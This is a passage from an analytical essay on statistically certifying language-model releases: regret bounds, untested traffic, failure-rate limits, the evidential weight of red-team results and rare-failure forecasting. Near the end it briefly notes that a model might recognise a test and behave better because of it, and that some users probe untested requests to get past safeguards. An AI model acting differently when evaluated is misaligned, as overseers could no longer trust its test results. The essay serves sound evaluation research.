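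A developer can do the equivalent by comparing its present model's success rates on the two bodies of traffic. This method fails in the running example. Model A succeeds on 76% of English chat and 70% of other requests, which suggests a λ of 0.06. That is below the break-even value of 0.133, so the developer would certify B. But B's success rate falls by 30 points, which the comparison cannot reveal because it uses only A's results.

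### Priors and sets of priors

A Bayesian developer assigns probabilities to the gap a₀ − a instead of setting a limit on it. B's expected overall advantage is a plus κ times the expected gap, so the developer releases B whenever the expected gap is above −a/κ. With a 5-point lead and κ at 0.30, this break-even value is again −0.167.

For example, suppose beliefs about the gap follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.20. B then has an 80% probability of being the better model, and the expected regret from releasing it is about 0.007. Someone who thinks B's developers tuned it for English chat might expect a gap of −0.20, which makes B's expected overall advantage −0.01, and would keep A. Testing more English prompts cannot settle this disagreement.

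A developer that cannot settle on one set of prior probabilities can use several. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues study decision-makers who have a single prior for whatever the data can reveal but allow any belief, within known limits, about the rest. Before the test, the developer can choose a decision rule that keeps the largest expected regret across all its priors low. Or it can wait for the results, update every prior, and choose the allocation that minimizes the largest expected regret.

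The two procedures can give different answers, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues do not recommend one over the other. In their setting, if the priors still disagree after the test about which model is better, the only best choice is to randomise. A Bayesian with a single prior never needs to do this. When the rule is chosen before the test, some all-or-nothing rules can do just as well if the test produces several separate measurements, because chance variation in those measurements already provides the hedge.

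### What is known about language models

Evidence about λ has to compare at least two models on at least two kinds of traffic, but much of the best-known evidence covers only one model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement from 26 August, says that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) adds that ChatGPT's ability to refer to previous conversations makes it even harder to keep safety consistent.

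If a model becomes less safe as conversations get longer, a developer that tests only short conversations will overestimate its safety. This can lead the developer to choose the wrong model only if some candidates degrade faster than others.

Comparing scores from separate short and long tests can also mislead. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, one of the company's safety tests has many more turns per conversation than its standard one. OpenAI also made that test harder on purpose and expected lower scores, so a model's drop from the standard test to the longer one can't be attributed to conversation length alone.

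Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports how GPT-5-thinking and OpenAI's earlier o3-high scored on a translated test of knowledge and problem-solving. GPT-5-thinking did slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, about the same in Brazilian Portuguese, and slightly better in eight languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Swahili. A developer choosing between the two would have preferred o3-high after testing only in western European languages, but would mostly have preferred GPT-5-thinking after testing only in Asian languages.

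These differences were small, which suggests that λ is small. But the leads were also small, and the break-even value shrinks with the lead. With a lead of half a point and κ at 0.30, the break-even value is only 1.7 points. Even slight variation can then reverse the choice, although the regret from a wrong choice would also be slight.

Much larger variation appeared when OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025. The company announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. *ChatGPT*, a news report on the update by The Decoder and heise online, gives the following rates of satisfactory responses.

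| Type of conversation | Before | After | Advantage of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | +14 points |
| Emotional dependency | 50% | 97% | +47 points |
| Psychosis or mania | 27% | 92% | +65 points |

The updated model is better in every row, though its advantage varies by 51 points. A test on suicide-related conversations alone would have identified the right version but greatly underestimated its lead on the other two problems. OpenAI had specifically trained the update to handle all three problems, so the consistent direction is weaker evidence about traffic that the training did not target.

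In another experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-relevant context to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. A developer that tested only everyday chats would therefore have found a tie. The break-even value for a tie is zero, so the test could not have justified either using the summaries or omitting them under any positive λ.

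How much a rare group of messages affects a model's overall advantage depends on how heavily each message is weighted. heise online reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01% of messages show signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. If every message counts equally, even a 65-point advantage on those messages adds only 0.0065 points to the model's overall advantage. If each of them counts as much as 1,000 ordinary messages, their share of the target population rises to about 9%, and the same advantage adds 5.9 points.

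OpenAI has since begun to build evaluations that simulate extended mental health conversations. If it runs them on several models, the results will show whether the models rank the same in long conversations as in short ones. A decline measured in only one model is not enough to show this.

### Choosing a value for λ

None of these comparisons supports a general λ for language models. The variation ranges from a few points to more than 50, depending on what the developers changed between the two models, so a developer needs evidence about its own candidates.

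One source is the variation inside the sampling frame. Following Ek and Zachariah's idea, the developer can set aside its results for one kind of request and check how well the other results predict them. In the running example, B leads by 22 points on English coding questions and trails by 2 points on other English chat. Its advantage therefore varies by 24 points (0.24) within the frame, well above the break-even value of 0.133, so the developer would rightly refuse to certify B.

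This check can still give too low a value, because agent tasks may differ more from English chat than kinds of English chat differ from each other. It can also give too high a value if the developer divides the test into many small groups, because sampling error alone will make some of the advantages look very different.

Past releases can also indicate how much a new model's advantage may fall on unsampled traffic. If the developer graded both models on that traffic after each release, it can calculate the fall each time. Suppose it has done this for 19 pairs of models and the largest fall was 12 points. If the next pair is as likely as any of the others to show the largest fall, the chance that its fall exceeds 12 points is at most 1 in 20. That assumption becomes doubtful when a new model has a new ability or was trained differently. Few developers will have 19 comparable releases, and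 with four the limit is only 1 in 5.

A small random sample of the missing traffic, if the developer can get one, is better than either method because it measures the gap directly.

### The case for and against a stated limit

The main argument for a variation limit is that assuming the worst case means ignoring almost everything people know about language models. Developers have evidence that many skills carry over between languages and tasks, and a decision method that discards this evidence will reject many sound choices.

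Opocher describes a result by Stoye in which the worst-case approach makes the test data irrelevant. The planner can choose a treatment separately for every value of a continuously varying trait. If outcomes may vary without limit between neighbouring values, and neither treatment's results are known in advance, the minimax-regret rule is to toss a coin for everyone. This is because no two people in the sample have exactly the same value, so nobody's result bears on anyone else's. If that variation is bounded, pooling data from different people can become optimal again. Nearly every detailed prompt to a chatbot is unique, so anyone who learns from a test of prompts is relying on some limit to how much outcomes vary between similar prompts.

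The objection to this assumption is that the choice of λ can decide the result without making that obvious. A developer that knows its lead and its κ can calculate which values of λ would support the release it wants. With a 5-point lead and κ at 0.30, B is certified if λ is 0.15 but not if λ is 0.18, and few people could justify choosing one value over the other. A larger test makes the result look more convincing, but unless it adds new kinds of traffic, it provides no evidence for the chosen λ.

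A developer that leaves λ out and releases the test winner as the better model, without mentioning unsampled traffic, is still in effect assuming that the winner's advantage there falls by less than the break-even value. Dominitz and Manski trace the machine-learning practice of judging models by test accuracy to a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman, who assumed that the data come from some unknown distribution. They suspect he meant the distribution that people want to make predictions about, and note that researchers have since often used such tests without making even this assumption.

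The developer can write down its λ, and the evidence for it, before it sees which model won, which reduces the temptation to pick a convenient number. It can also set separate limits for languages, files and agent tasks, so that people with different expertise can check them. When both models' failure rates are close to zero, a limit in percentage points is too coarse, and a limit on the ratio between the rates is usually more informative.

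## Failure rates and severe harms that the bound does not certify

A low regret bound shows that a developer's way of choosing performs, on average, nearly as well as the best available option. The chosen model may still be unsafe, because regret measures only the gap between options.

### Two bad models

Suppose a developer tests two models on a fully representative sample of medical conversations. Model A gives bad advice in 30% of them and model B in 31%. Releasing A has no regret, and releasing B has a regret of 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.05. Either choice is at or near the best available, but users would still get bad advice in almost a third of conversations.

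The result depends on what counts as an option, since Manski and Tetenov measure regret against the best treatment in a stated set. If the developer could also decline medical questions and refer people to a doctor, and it values that outcome at 0.85 on average, the regrets change:

| Option | Mean outcome | Regret if only A and B are available | Regret if declining is also available |
|---|---|---|---|
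| Release A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Release B | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Decline and refer | 0.85 | – | 0 |

A developer that can hold back both models should therefore include that option. It then has to assign a value to declining, which requires judging how much a refusal harms the user. If it sets the value at 0.60, releasing A again has no regret, and the advice is as bad as before.

A high regret bound also does not mean that either model is dangerous. With κ at 0.30 and 400 prompts per model, the worst-case bound is 0.315 even if the true failure rates are 1 in 1,000 requests for A and 2 in 1,000 for B.

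### One model's failure rate

To judge safety, the developer needs a limit on how often the chosen model fails. Let r be its failure rate on sampled traffic. Its failure rate on unsampled traffic could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall failure rate lies between

(1 − κ)r and (1 − κ)r + κ.

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 random cases from the frame and finds no failures. The 95% upper limit on r is the failure rate at which this result would still occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.001. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. If κ is 0.10, the upper limit on the overall rate is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10, or about 10.1%, and 10 of those 10.1 percentage points come from the unsampled traffic.

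A limit on the ratio between the two failure rates helps a great deal. If failures are at most 20 times as frequent on unsampled traffic as on sampled traffic, the overall rate is at most

0.90r + 0.10 × 20r = 2.9r,

or about 0.29%. The table gives 95% upper limits on the overall failure rate after a test with no failures.

| Unsampled share κ | 3,000 cases | 300,000 cases | 3,000 cases, ratio of at most 20 |
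|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.12% |
| 0.10 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0.29% |
| 0.30 | 30.1% | 30.0% | 0.67% |

Without the ratio limit, a developer can certify an overall failure rate below 1% only if κ is below 1%, no matter how many cases it tests.

The ratio has a break-even value, like the variation limit in the previous section. With κ at 0.10 and 3,000 clean cases, the overall rate stays below 1% as long as failures are no more than about 91 times as frequent on unsampled traffic as on sampled traffic. The developer can publish that figure and let readers judge it. But using a ratio to extrapolate from a rate near zero is risky. If a model never fails on English chat, any finite ratio implies that it never fails on agent tasks either, and few people would accept that without separate evidence.

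If both models fail far more often on agent tasks than on chat, the choice between them may still be sound, but a safety claim based on chat alone would be wrong.

### More data or better data

Some decisions, such as how many staff to assign to complaints, require a single estimate of the failure rate. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data*, studied how to make such an estimate when part of the population is unobserved. They used squared error as the loss, so the regret of an estimate is its mean squared error.

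If the developer knew r exactly, the best estimate by the minimax-regret criterion would be the midpoint of the interval for the overall rate, (1 − κ)r + κ/2. With a finite test, the developer replaces r with the failure rate among the K cases it observed. The maximum regret of this midpoint estimate is

¼[(1 − κ)²/K + κ²].

The first term comes from sampling error, which is greatest when r is one half. The second arises because the true rate can be up to κ/2 from the midpoint. With κ at 0.10 and 3,000 cases, the maximum regret is 0.00257, equivalent to an error of about 5 percentage points. If the developer reported the test's failure rate as the overall rate, the error could be 10 points. Dominitz and Manski note that this practice is common among researchers but well motivated only if the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones.

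The midpoint is a poor estimate for rare failures, since it is 5% even after 3,000 cases without a failure. It is this high because squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and the criterion guards against the possibility that the model fails on every unsampled request. A developer reporting on safety would do better to publish the whole interval.

The formula is more useful for deciding how to spend a testing budget. Suppose a cheap test case costs c₁ and can come only from the sampling frame, while a case drawn from all traffic costs c₂. With a budget of B, the more expensive cases give the lower maximum regret if B is above

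[c₂ − (1 − κ)²c₁]/κ².

For example, an English chat might cost $1 to run and grade, while a random request from all traffic costs $10 because some need translators or a simulated computer. The threshold is then:

| Unsampled share κ | Budget above which better data wins |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | $106 |
| 0.10 | $919 |
| 0.01 | about $90,200 |

These budgets are small because cheap cases never reduce the κ² term. At κ = 0.10, 100 random cases from all traffic give as low a maximum regret as an unlimited number of cheap ones. With $919, pooling about 75 cheap cases with 84 expensive ones lowers the maximum regret by roughly a quarter compared with buying only one kind.

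The idea predates the formula. In their 1954 assessment of the Kinsey study of male sexual behaviour, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey argued that it was worth spending far more money to interview someone who had refused than to interview a new subject.

Twenty-nine clean cases drawn at random from all traffic give a 95% upper limit of 9.8% on the failure rate. That is slightly lower than the limit from 3,000 clean cases drawn from a frame that leaves out 10% of traffic. But 29 cases are far too few to detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests. To detect rare failures, a developer needs both broad coverage and a very large number of cases.

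### What a clean red-team result can establish

In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur calculated how much a developer can conclude when such a test finds none.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

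[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With p at 1% and 458 prompts, this equals about 0.1, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now consider the lower one about ten times as likely. The table gives the number of prompts needed for different claims, assuming none of the prompts produces a failure.

| Claim | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift 2-fold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
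| A model with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator that starts from even odds, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, needs the 100-fold shift.

Kaur applied these figures to eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a result with no harmful answers cannot shift the odds even 2-fold once the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

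Kaur uses these results both to defend benchmarks and to criticise them. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as one harmful answer. But a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single one is also evidence for the lower rate. At 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer is instead evidence for the higher rate, and it is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result.

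The sample sizes also assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain families of similar ones. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed in the easiest column of the table.

Testing more prompts from a benchmark does not correct for a mismatch between the benchmark and real traffic. Kaur measured that mismatch by comparing two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Benchmark prompts were more similar to one another (0.18) than to the real queries (0.057) on a measure based on word frequencies. A measure based on a neural network's representation of each text gave 0.19 and 0.055.

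LMSYS-Chat-1M is a sample of ordinary use, so Kaur concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, which their designers never meant them to do. The benchmark prompts might still be close to what people with harmful aims send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to check them against. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

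### Forecasting from a test to a whole deployment

If an evaluation finds no failures in 3,000 cases, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a product that handles a million requests a day. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict rare failures without waiting to observe them.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a given answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in a test was acceptable, evaluators can still learn from it that some queries came closer to failure than others.

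The highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, which gives a forecast of 10⁻¹·⁸, or nearly 2%, for the riskiest query in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

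In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time, which is worse for safety. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken far more computing.

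*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed to estimate rare failure rates. The method samples answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights and uses a language model to classify which answers are harmful.

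Angell and colleagues also found that these probabilities can depend heavily on wording. They had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one question, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording. An effect this large would make it hard for a developer to defend a 20-fold limit on the difference between sampled and unsampled traffic for requests of this kind.

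Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so both parts contained versions of the same questions, and the experiment provides little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for new kinds of request.

Other work estimates even rarer events. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concerns benchmarks on which models now score almost perfectly. At 99.9% accuracy, a model makes 1,000 errors in a million queries, while at 99.999% it makes 10. The method learns which inputs are prone to failure, tests those more often and corrects for the oversampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which ordinary sampling is impractical.

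*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it. At each stage, the researchers keep the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour, generate similar prompts and raise the threshold. If they keep the top 10% in each of three stages, and 20% of the last group crosses the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They measured excessively long and repetitive answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

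Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts artificially, and their estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They state that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in deployment.

These methods all need fewer test cases, but they don't reduce κ. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which amounts to assuming that κ is 0 and that traffic doesn't change. Forecasts from English chat therefore apply to a larger volume of English chat, and extending them to agent tasks requires a separate assumption.

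### Severe harms and the outcome range

The regret bound becomes large when outcomes include severe harms, because both its terms are proportional to the outcome range, M. Suppose one severe harm counts as much as 1,000 ordinary failures, so that M is 1,000. To keep regret below 0.05 ordinary failures per request, κ must be below 0.05/1,000, or 1 request in 20,000. Even with κ at 0, the formula for two models requires about 74 million cases per model. The exact calculation for outcomes that are either harmless or severe still requires roughly 6 million.

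These numbers are so large partly because the worst case is absurd. The bound allows for states in which one model causes a severe harm on every unsampled request and the other never does. A developer that can limit the rate of severe harm can exclude such states. If neither model causes a severe harm on more than 1 in 10,000 unsampled requests, and κ is 0.10, severe harms add at most

0.10 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.01

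to the coverage term, instead of 100. All the difficulty then lies in justifying the figure of 1 in 10,000 for traffic that the developer has not tested.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, regret has no bound, even with full coverage. Suppose a harm occurs once in a million requests. A random test of 10,000 requests would miss it 99% of the time. If the harm is as bad as 10 million ordinary failures, it does as much harm on average as ten ordinary failures on every request. Without a limit on its severity, the average harm could be arbitrarily large. Manski and Tetenov left unbounded outcomes for future research.

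A developer can restore a bound by giving every harm above some level the same score, but the bound then applies only to the capped scores, and the real loss could be far larger. It is more honest to use regret to choose between models on ordinary quality, and to set a separate requirement for severe harms that each model must meet to be considered.

### People who look for untested requests

Some users of an AI model choose their requests to get around its safeguards. If a developer has tested one kind of harmful request and fixed the model's response to it, these users have a reason to try another kind, so their requests are more likely than most to be of a kind that evaluations did not sample.

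A small share of traffic can account for most of the harm. Suppose that 100 of every million requests come from people who have found an untested weakness, and that the model gives harmful answers to half of them. On the remaining traffic, it gives one harmful answer per million requests. About 50 of every 51 harmful answers then come from 0.01% of the traffic, where the failure rate is 500,000 times as high as elsewhere.

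The interval for the failure rate still holds in this example. With κ at 0.0001, its upper limit for the overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, and the true rate is about half that. But if the product handles a million requests a day, that limit allows about 100 harmful answers daily, which is little comfort if each harm is severe.

The developer would also have trouble showing that κ was so small. It would have to check about 30,000 random requests and find every one admissible to put a 95% upper limit of 0.01% on the inadmissible share. That limit would apply to past traffic, and people may discover the weakness only after release. Manski and Tetenov's assumption that κ is known and fixed is reasonable for trial entry criteria but much less reasonable for deployment traffic.

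If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five models. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. A developer that scored one answer per question would rate the two models equally, but one concerned about users who keep trying would prefer Qwen.

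Random samples of ordinary traffic are a poor way to find such weaknesses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, still recommends stress tests for rare, severe risks. The study set its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000.

Skilled testers who adapt to the model's answers can provide much stronger evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a campaign informative.

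A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. The developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability to learn how often it succeeds against unsafe models. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report this rate. The rate would overstate how strongly a failed campaign suggests that the new model is safe if that model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

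Jones and colleagues suggest that after release, developers could track the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and keep updating the forecast. This would pick up some changes in what people ask, including new attempts at misuse, before a harmful answer appeared. It would not cover traffic the developer cannot read, or copies of the model that other people run on their own computers.
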